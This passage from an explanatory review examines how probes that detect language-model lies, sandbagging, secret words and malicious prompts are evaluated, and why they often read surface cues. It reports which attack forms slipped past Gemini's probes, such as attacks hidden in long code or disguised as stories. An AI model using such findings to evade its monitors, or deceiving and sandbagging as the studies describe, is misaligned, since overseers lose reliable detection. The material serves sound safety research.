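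To reduce this problem, Cooney and colleagues kept only those responses from their own model organisms in which the written reasoning showed clear signs of the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected new tasks, such as translation. Their gender models acted on it in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for another, compared with 49% for a similar model from *Liars' Bench*. Filtering responses by their written reasoning favours detectors that read it, which partly explains why a language model that did so had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies.

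They also checked harm-pressure choice, the setting where Goyal and colleagues' probes performed near chance. Its questions come from a multiple-choice test about dangerous weapons. A second model disagreed with the answer marked correct for 34% of the replies labelled lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The second model may sometimes have been wrong, but spot checks by hand found a similar error rate in the questions.

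A short calculation shows how much wrong labels could matter. Let a be the share of labelled lies that are really honest, and b the share of replies labelled honest that are really lies. If the errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If every disputed label were wrong, a would be 0.34 and b would be 0.13, and a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only 0.765. Even that many errors can't explain a score of 0.49, which would correspond to a true AUROC of about 0.48. Random errors can't reverse a signal unless a + b is greater than 1, so the reversals on sandbagging need another explanation, such as a cue.

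Labelling errors that follow a pattern are a bigger problem than random ones, because a detector can learn the pattern. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled a reply as a possible lie if it contradicted the model's answer to a neutral version of the question. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels and changed about 25% of them. For self-sycophancy, in which a model favours its own earlier answers, 46% of the labels were unstable. By the formula above, no detector could reach 0.95 on the trained types if random errors in the two classes added up to more than 10%. So either the revised labels are mostly right, or the detectors also learned patterns in the labelling errors.

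Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor transfer, and in two of them, some answers labelled as lies may not be lies. Some may be reflexes, as when an unsure model changes its answer because the user has hinted at another. A role or a prompt may also change what the model believes, so that a model playing a press officer isn't contradicting any belief it holds at the time. The third explanation is that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In one setting, models chose an option because it had a star next to it, then gave reasons that never mentioned the star. If the part of the computation that writes the reasons has no information about the star's effect, training can't teach the model to report it.

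### What role-play reveals about the cues

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the cues directly. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, half of them written as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. As with Ghosh's scholar of 1500, it's debatable what a model believes while it plays such a part. von Klinski and colleagues count a response as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. They tested eight probes from earlier work, one of them in two versions.

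In the first test, the true answers followed an ordinary system prompt and the false answers followed a prompt that set up the character. Most of the earlier probes did well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But because the system prompt alone distinguished true answers from false ones, a probe could succeed by detecting that the model was playing a part. In the second test, both answers followed the character's prompt, and the true answer was inserted as if the model had given it.

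The table shows results for some of the probes on Llama-3.3-70B. The last column gives results from a separate test of whether a probe detects obedience instead of truth. For example, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The false answer "[11]" follows the formatting instruction, while the true answer "(13)" breaks it.

| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Obedience test |
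|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false facts, stated and negated, in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' new data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

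The "Did you lie?" probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when both answers followed the same prompt. Under a flat-earther's prompt, the true answer disobeys the instruction to play the part, so a probe that treats disobedience as a sign of lying ranks the answers backwards. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on the obedience test, and the exception ranked answers backwards on two of the four other tests. But obedience can't be the only cue, because two of the lowest-scoring probes on the obedience test did well under the shared prompt.

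To break the link, von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. They included both the wrong answer, which follows the instruction, and the right one, which doesn't, and labelled each as true or false. The resulting linear probe had an AUROC of at least 0.900 in both role-play tests on all three models.

The probe's perfect score on the obedience test is less impressive, as the researchers point out, because they had designed the training data to remove that cue. The role-play results are better evidence, since no characters appeared in the training data. But the lies in these tests all contradict well-known facts, and the probe learned from facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. The experiment doesn't show whether the probe would detect sandbagging or a lie about the model's own goals.

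On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and on two similar tests, one for likely wording and one for the character's beliefs. But its AUROC was only 0.171 under the shared character prompt, so it probably also relies on cues that these tests don't cover.

### Would several specialised probes do better?

If a probe for one kind of lie misses others, a developer could train a separate probe for each kind. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They adapted Apollo's method by varying the instructions in the training data, writing pairs of honest and deceptive instructions for 16 types of deception, such as white lies, evasion and concealment. They tested the probes on ten datasets of replies from Gemma-2-9B.

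The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC across 2,000 probes, and the choice of training facts for only 2.5%. This fits the easy transfer between subjects in *Rift*. A lie probe of this sort seems to depend far more on how researchers got the model to lie than on what it lied about.

Apollo's original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen using a few examples from three of the datasets, reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. Probes trained on a dataset's own examples had a held-out AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The specialised probes therefore closed only about a third of the gap between Apollo's original instructions and the probes trained on each dataset.

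The 0.797 is also too high as a forecast, because Natarajan and colleagues picked each winner using the same labelled examples they then scored it on. When they instead picked the winner on half of each dataset and ranked the probes again on the other half, the winner came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for random choice. The choice therefore reflects real differences between the probes, but a monitor's operator would need labelled lies of the relevant kind to make it.

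An operator might instead know in advance which type of lie to look for. Natarajan and colleagues simulated this with machine-written data for each of the 16 types. The matching probe ranked in the top three for its type in eight cases, compared with two or three expected by chance, and it beat the probe based on Apollo's original instructions in 12. A prompt had asked for these lies too, and a developer worried about a model's unknown goals may not know which type to expect.

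One of their examples shows a failure like those in the obedience test. A model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company, and an airline executive asks about faults in the 737 MAX. When the model answers truthfully, the original probe flags the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained with instructions about outright lies correctly classifies it as honest. On the set of MASK questions that this example represents, the original probe's AUROC was 0.374 and the best specialised probe's was 0.697.

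### Does training pick the wrong features?

A model's activations might contain a general representation of deception even if a probe transfers poorly, because the probe may have learned other features that separate the training examples just as well. Yoo and Skapars tested this possibility with their role-play probe on Llama-3.1-8B. They split the activations into *principal components*, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and kept the first 100.

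Then they searched for a small set of components that would make the probe transfer. At each step they added the component that most improved AUROC on the new dataset, retraining the probe on role-play data alone. The search stopped after an average of 8 to 15 components, depending on the dataset. The table gives AUROC for the two harder datasets, one about reporting insider trading and one about sandbagging.

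| Components available to the role-play probe | Insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Chosen from descriptions, without those labels | 0.881 | 0.662 |

With the chosen components, the role-play probe nearly matched probes trained on the new datasets, which reached 0.869 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars conclude that whether a probe transfers depends largely on which part of the activations it uses.

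But the search used labelled lies from the new dataset, and anyone who has those can train a probe on them directly. The search might also succeed without any shared representation of deception. Suppose each of the 100 components was related to lying in both datasets, but the sign of the relationship in one didn't predict its sign in the other. About half would have the same sign in both by chance, and a search guided by the new labels would find them. Yoo and Skapars scored the probe on examples that the search had not used, but those examples came from the same new dataset and would show the same chance agreement.

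Selecting components without target labels therefore gives better evidence. For each component, a language model read the role-play replies where it had the highest and lowest values, described the difference between them, and rated how well that difference would carry over to other kinds of deception. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that got the top rating twice. On insider trading, this closed 78% of the performance gap between using all the activations and choosing components with labels, which is hard to attribute to chance. On sandbagging, it closed only 25%. Both results come from one model, one training dataset, and a layer that earlier work had found best for transfer.

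## Which tests show whether a probe reads the concept or a cue?

A researcher can investigate a high held-out score in five ways. She can compare the probe with a classifier trained only on the text, train a probe on arbitrary labels, vary a suspected cue independently of the label, leave whole groups of items out of training, or change the model's activations along the probe's direction. Each test rules out only some explanations of the score.

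### Comparing the probe with a text-only baseline

A text-only baseline has no access to the language model. The researcher trains it on the same items as the probe, with the same split, and compares the two scores. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* describes a typical design. Each text becomes a list of word counts, and a logistic regression learns one weight per word, so the baseline is the same kind of classifier as the probe with counts in place of activations. In the simplest version, each count is multiplied by

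log(N / n)

where N is the number of training texts and n is the number that contain the word. A word like "the", which occurs in nearly every text, then counts for almost nothing. The study also tried pairs of adjacent words, sequences of three to five characters, and the length of the text alone. It used the best of these as its baseline.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, ran such a comparison on probes that detect malicious prompts. They trained each probe on one collection of malicious prompts and one of harmless prompts, and tested it on a random 20% of the same two collections. Probe accuracy was above 98% in every model tested. Their baseline was naive Bayes, which counts how often each word or short word sequence occurs in each class and picks the class that makes the new text more probable. It scored between 84% and 100%, and above 95% for most pairs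 of collections.

In this design, all the malicious prompts come from one collection and all the harmless prompts from another. The collections have different writers and usual phrasings, so a classifier can succeed by recognising either one. Even at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, probes in three models were 94% to 98% accurate.

As with the word classifiers for membership inference, if a baseline matches the probe, the held-out score is no longer evidence that the probe detects the concept, but the match doesn't show what the probe detects. So Wang and colleagues needed other experiments to argue that their probes had learned superficial patterns.

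If the probe clearly beats the baseline, it must be using something the baseline can't get from the words. The margin varies a lot between concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorted questions into six levels of cognitive complexity. Its probes were 90% accurate, compared with 73% for word counts and 17% for guessing. For replies that flatter the user, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that word counts trailed the probe by 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC on a Gemma model and by 0.03 to 0.08 on a Llama model. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 from words alone for toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For sentiment, words alone reached 0.83 and activations 0.97, which makes sense because sentiment depends on combinations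 such as "not bad".

But even a wide margin doesn't show that the probe reads the concept. In the Tripoli example, the cue is how familiar the pairing of city and country is. If every city and country appears equally often in true and false statements, single words don't predict the label, so a word-count classifier would score about 50%. A probe that detected only familiar pairings would still score 97%, a margin of about 47 points.

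A small question set can also make the probe's margin over the baseline too wide. A word-count classifier learns nothing about words missing from its training texts, while a language model's activations are similar for words with similar meanings. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the baseline's AUROC for toxicity was 0.84 with 500 training labels and 0.90 with about 5,100. A researcher with 400 statements could therefore underestimate how well word counts can predict the label. She could also overestimate the probe's accuracy if she picks the best of many layers using the test items. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports the probe's peak accuracy minus that of the strongest baseline, and if the peak was picked this way, some of the margin is due to chance.

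### Training on arbitrary labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorizing. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, one of 45 categories, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar is no help with such labels. A probe can only identify the word and remember which category it received. They defined

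selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the arbitrary labels

| Probe | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same with far fewer hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large network are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the network could have got most of its score by memorizing words. Shrinking the network raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting, did not reliably help.

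The same test works on a set of paraphrases if the researcher assigns the arbitrary labels by claim. On the earlier set of 1,000 claims in two wordings each, the probe that only memorizes claims scores 90% on both the real and the arbitrary labels, so its selectivity is zero. If she instead gave every statement its own random label, the labels for the two wordings of a claim would be unrelated, and the probe would score 50% on the arbitrary labels. Its selectivity would then be 40 points, even though it does not detect truth.

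Selectivity can't distinguish a probe that reads the concept from one that reads a cue, because arbitrary labels are unrelated to both. If the researcher splits the set by claim, a probe that detects truth and a probe that detects familiar pairings would both score 97% on the real labels and about 50% on the arbitrary ones, a selectivity of about 47 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, takes high selectivity to mean that the model encodes the target property, but this only follows if the question set has no cues.

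Some studies run a weaker version, shuffling the training labels but grading the probe against the correct test labels. Abdelwahab and colleagues did this for their ambition probe. Any probe is then expected to score at chance, even one that has memorized every training item, because the shuffled labels have no relation to the correct ones. This test can reveal a programming error but not memorizing. It also reveals little about cues, as *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) illustrates. Its probe distinguished ten emotions with 63.6% accuracy, and shuffling the labels lowered the score to 10.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. But a classifier using word counts scored 54.6%, so its lead over guessing was 83% as large as the probe's.

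Control tasks have also drawn criticism as a measure of memorization. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they can be easier than real language, because they give each word a single arbitrary label, while a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the arbitrary labels dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on how easily the probe can identify a word from the activations, as well as on the probe's capacity. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), so Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer's higher accuracy could come from word identity rather than a better representation of grammar.

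### Crossing the cue with the label

Once the researcher suspects a cue, she can collect items in which it disagrees with the label, as Devbunova did with benchmark layout. For a concept and a cue that are each present or absent, there are four combinations, and she needs items of every one. She can then compare the probe's average scores. These are invented:

| | Familiar pairing | Unfamiliar pairing |
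|---|---|---|
| True statement | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| False statement | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Changing a statement from false to true raises the score by 0.50 in both columns. Changing the pairing from unfamiliar to familiar raises it by 0.35 in both rows, so the cue has 70% as much effect as the concept. If individual scores are close to these averages, a cut-off of 0.5 still classifies every statement correctly. The verdicts alone would then not reveal the cue, as in Klein's example of a mixed score.

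Wang and colleagues tested whether probes detect harmful content or the usual phrasing of malicious prompts. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in a prompt and keep its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes had been at least 98.6% accurate on the originals but recognized only 8% to 37% of these new versions as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, the probes recognized 83% to 100% of them. The probes also reacted to vocabulary, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of safe questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

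These results are much stronger evidence of a cue than the naive Bayes scores, but the experiment has no harmful content that GPT-4o rephrased in the same way. It has harmful content only in the usual phrasing, and harmless content in both phrasings. A probe that labeled everything in unfamiliar wording harmless would have done just as well on the rephrased prompts.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) found the opposite result. It trained probes to predict which capabilities a request calls for and tested them on 220 requests with misleading surface cues. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes beat a word-count classifier by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the kind of capability, so they must have used more than the words that misled the classifier.

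Crossing only tests the cues that the researcher thought of. Each new yes-or-no cue also doubles the number of combinations, so three cues and a yes-or-no label already need 16 kinds of item. Removing the known cues may not change much either. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) removed all the shortcuts it had identified in classifiers of malicious prompts, and their average AUROC on mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because the classifiers could rely on other features.

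### Leaving out one group at a time

The researcher can test for a cue she hasn't identified if she can name the groups of items it might be tied to. She trains the probe on all templates but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each template. She can do the same with generators, periods or kinds of case. Every group needs both positive and negative items.

A high score shows that the probe doesn't depend on anything peculiar to one group. It doesn't rule out a cue that all the groups share, such as one common to machine-written text. The test also depends on choosing the right groups, which aren't always visible in the text.

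In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to use a secret word such as "moon" without saying it. Probes identified the word almost perfectly, even from replies to unrelated requests. But examples from the same copy were in both the training and test sets, so Bersia and Gaintseva warn that the probes might detect traces of the particular copy, not the word. Four copies shared each secret word, so a stricter test would be to train the probes on three of them and test on the fourth.

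### When the ranking holds but the cut-off fails

A probe may score poorly on a left-out group because it no longer ranks positive items above negative ones, or because it still ranks them well but its cut-off no longer separates them. The second problem is called *threshold shift*.

Suppose a probe gives true statements a score w·h + b of about 2 and false ones about −2, with the cut-off at 0. A new template adds the same vector c to every activation, and w·c is 5. True statements now score about 7 and false ones about 3. The probe therefore classifies every statement as true, and its accuracy on a balanced test is 50%, but its AUROC is still 1. Moving the cut-off to 5 would restore its original accuracy.

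*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested how well probes transfer between 20 domains. AUROC barely changed, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. Accuracy at a fixed cut-off fell from 90.3% to 88.0% on average, but to about 56% in the worst cases. A cut-off that gave a false-alarm rate of 5% in one domain typically gave 7% in another, but 26% to 31% in the worst twentieth of cases. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the best cut-off ranged from 0.01 for some left-out datasets to 0.73 for another.

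Researchers sometimes report transfer results that can't distinguish threshold shift from a loss of ranking. Wang and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.1-70B that was 99.4% accurate on held-out prompts. On new collections, it correctly cleared 94.6% of harmless prompts but caught only 0.5% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench. The probe fails at that cut-off, but it may still rank malicious prompts above most harmless ones. Each new collection contained a single class, so the published accuracies give only one point on the curve that determines AUROC, a 0.5% detection rate at a 5.4% false-alarm rate. The AUROC could be as high as 0.946 if a slightly lower cut-off would catch every malicious prompt, or as low as 0.005 if the probe would catch almost none until the cut-off was very low.

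The researcher should report both the AUROC on the new group and the accuracy at a cut-off she fixed beforehand. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) makes the same distinction for jailbreak detectors, and also compares the intended false-alarm rate with the actual one on a second set of harmless prompts. Resetting the cut-off usually requires labelled items from the new source. If nearly all of an operator's traffic is harmless, the operator can instead choose a cut-off that flags, say, 1% of it, which requires no labels. This controls false alarms but doesn't measure how many real cases the probe will miss.

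### Changing the activations and watching the model

All the tests so far treat the model as fixed. In an intervention, the researcher changes the activations during a run and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. She can add a multiple of the probe's direction w to an activation, or remove it with

h′ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

which leaves an activation whose product with w is zero. If adding the truth direction makes the model accept false statements, the direction has some influence on what the model does. She should compare it with random directions of the same length, since a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model's output.

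Changing a model's answers by adding a probe's direction to its activation doesn't prove that the direction represents the concept. Suppose the probe's direction is w = t + c, where t is the direction for truth and c is a perpendicular direction for familiar pairings, both of length 1. Suppose also that the model's tendency to answer "true" is proportional to c·h, where h is the activation, so it depends only on familiarity. Adding w to h raises c·h by c·w = 1, and the model answers "true" to more statements because of the c component alone.

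The lack of an effect doesn't rule out that the probe reads the concept, either. The model may also represent truth in a direction perpendicular to w and use that direction to answer, so removing w wouldn't change the answer. This is a realistic possibility, because Ying and colleagues found five perpendicular directions that all classified true and false statements well. Or the researcher may have intervened at a layer after the model had used the information.

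A model may also represent a concept that it doesn't express. Bersia and Gaintseva trained *activation oracles*, language models that answer questions about another model's activations, to interpret the copies with secret words. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on ordinary activations named the secret word 94% of the time, while oracles trained on copies that shared the secret word named it only 35% of the time. Probes could still find the word in the oracles' own activations, so a researcher who judged only by the oracles' answers would have wrongly concluded that the oracles had no information about it.

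Interventions are most useful for testing claims about what a model uses. A monitor's direction doesn't need to cause anything, as long as the scores are accurate on the cases it will be used on. Conversely, Heidari and colleagues found a direction that changed what models wrote but barely predicted it.

### An invented example with 480 questions

Suppose a researcher builds a truth probe from 480 statements. Three generators each wrote 20 statements for every combination of four templates and two periods, and half of each batch of 20 are true. She fixes the layer and the cut-off method in advance, then tests the probe in four ways. All the figures here are invented.

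| What is new in the test | Training items per run | Runs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the items (random split) | 384 | 5 | 96% |
| The generator | 320 | 3 | 88% |
| The period | 240 | 2 | 90% |
| The template | 360 | 4 | 71% |

The 96% estimates accuracy on new statements from the same three generators, four templates and two periods. If the statements are otherwise independent, the 95% interval is about 94% to 97%.

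The other rows show that the probe relies heavily on features of the templates and less on features of the generators and periods. Part of the drop for periods could come from the smaller training set, which she can check by training on 240 items from a random split. She should also look at the two period runs separately. If training on the older period and testing on the newer one gives 87%, and the reverse gives 93%, then 87% is the relevant figure for a monitor, because a monitor only runs on text newer than its training data.

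The average of 71% hides large differences between templates:

| Left-out template | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 0.97 |
| B | 81% | 0.90 |
| C | 60% | 0.64 |
| D | 51% | 0.94 |

The probe ranks statements well on template D and needs a new cut-off there, but it ranks them poorly on template C, where no cut-off will help much.

If she treated all 480 statements behind the 71% as independent, she would put the margin of error at about 4 points. That margin is too small for a claim about new templates in general, for the same reason that the design effect reduces the effective size of a clustered test. She has tested four templates, so she has four observations, which are 92, 81, 60 and 51. Their standard deviation is 18.8 points, and the standard error of their average is 18.8/√4 = 9.4. With four observations, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors either way, or 30 points,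 which gives a range from 41% to just over 100%. The normal approximation behind this interval is crude, and the four runs share training data. Still, results from four templates are very weak evidence about a fifth.

If she spread the same 480 statements over 20 templates that varied about as much, the margin would fall to about 10 points. She has even fewer generators (three) and periods (two). Checkervarty's advice to include every kind of conversation in the training data is about making a better probe, but variety is just as important in the test data.

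She also can't combine the rows to predict the probe's accuracy when all the features change at once, because each grouped test changes only one. To test a new generator and a new template together, she would have to test on 40 statements at a time and train on the 240 that share neither a generator nor a template with them. The accuracy could well be below 71%.

Suppose the probe scores 96% on the random split and 71% on new templates, while a word-count classifier scores 94% and 55%. The probe leads by only 2 points on the random split, so its 96% is weak evidence that it uses anything beyond the words. Its 16-point lead on new templates suggests that some of what it learned depends less on the wording.

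### How Google tested its probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues wanted probes that would work on real traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they made every test set differ from the training data. Their training prompts were mostly short. The test sets included conversations that become malicious over several turns, jailbreaks, attacks that another model had disguised as stories, and attacks hidden in very long prompts. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

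They also kept near copies of training requests out of the test set. They made the long attacks by inserting short malicious requests into large amounts of code. Of the 2,147 long attacks, 1,711 (about 80%) contained a request that matched one in the short training data. They excluded these and kept the other 436, so that the probes weren't tested on requests used in training.

Kramár and colleagues set each probe's cut-off on separate validation data, so if the best cut-off is different on the test data, the probe's measured error rises, as it would in use. They chose the cut-off that minimized a weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The table shows error rates for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified the prompts directly from their text.

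| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 13.6% |
| Probe they selected | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 0.7% |

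The averaging probe missed nearly all the long attacks, although a test on short attacks alone would have made it look usable. Averaging is a likely cause. If 100 tokens of an attack score 10 each and 900,000 tokens of code score −1 each, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. The second probe has the same kind of training but uses the highest value of a moving average. It missed only 1.7% of the long attacks, so the individual tokens' scores still contained information about them. But it also raised far too many false alarms, including on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

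The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected weights the tokens within short windows and uses the highest-scoring window. It did about as well as Gemini on short attacks and better on long ones, but it missed 42% of the attacks disguised as stories, while Gemini missed 21%.

Some of the harmless test prompts are legitimate questions about cybersecurity, such as how a past breach happened. These share much of their vocabulary with attacks, so they test whether the probe relies on that vocabulary. The selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of them, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, so security vocabulary, or something that goes with it, raises the score. But the probe can't be relying on vocabulary alone, because it didn't flag most of these questions.

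### Words for reporting a score

A report of a probe's accuracy should state which features the test items shared with the training items, and how many groups each transfer result is based on. For the invented truth probe, this takes only a few sentences:

On new statements from the three generators, four templates and two periods used in training, the probe was 96% accurate and a word-count classifier 94%. On templates absent from training, the probe averaged 71% at a cut-off fixed in advance, and the word-count classifier averaged 55%. The probe's accuracy ranged from 51% to 92% across the four templates, and its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.97. We have not tested the probe on a new generator and a new template together.
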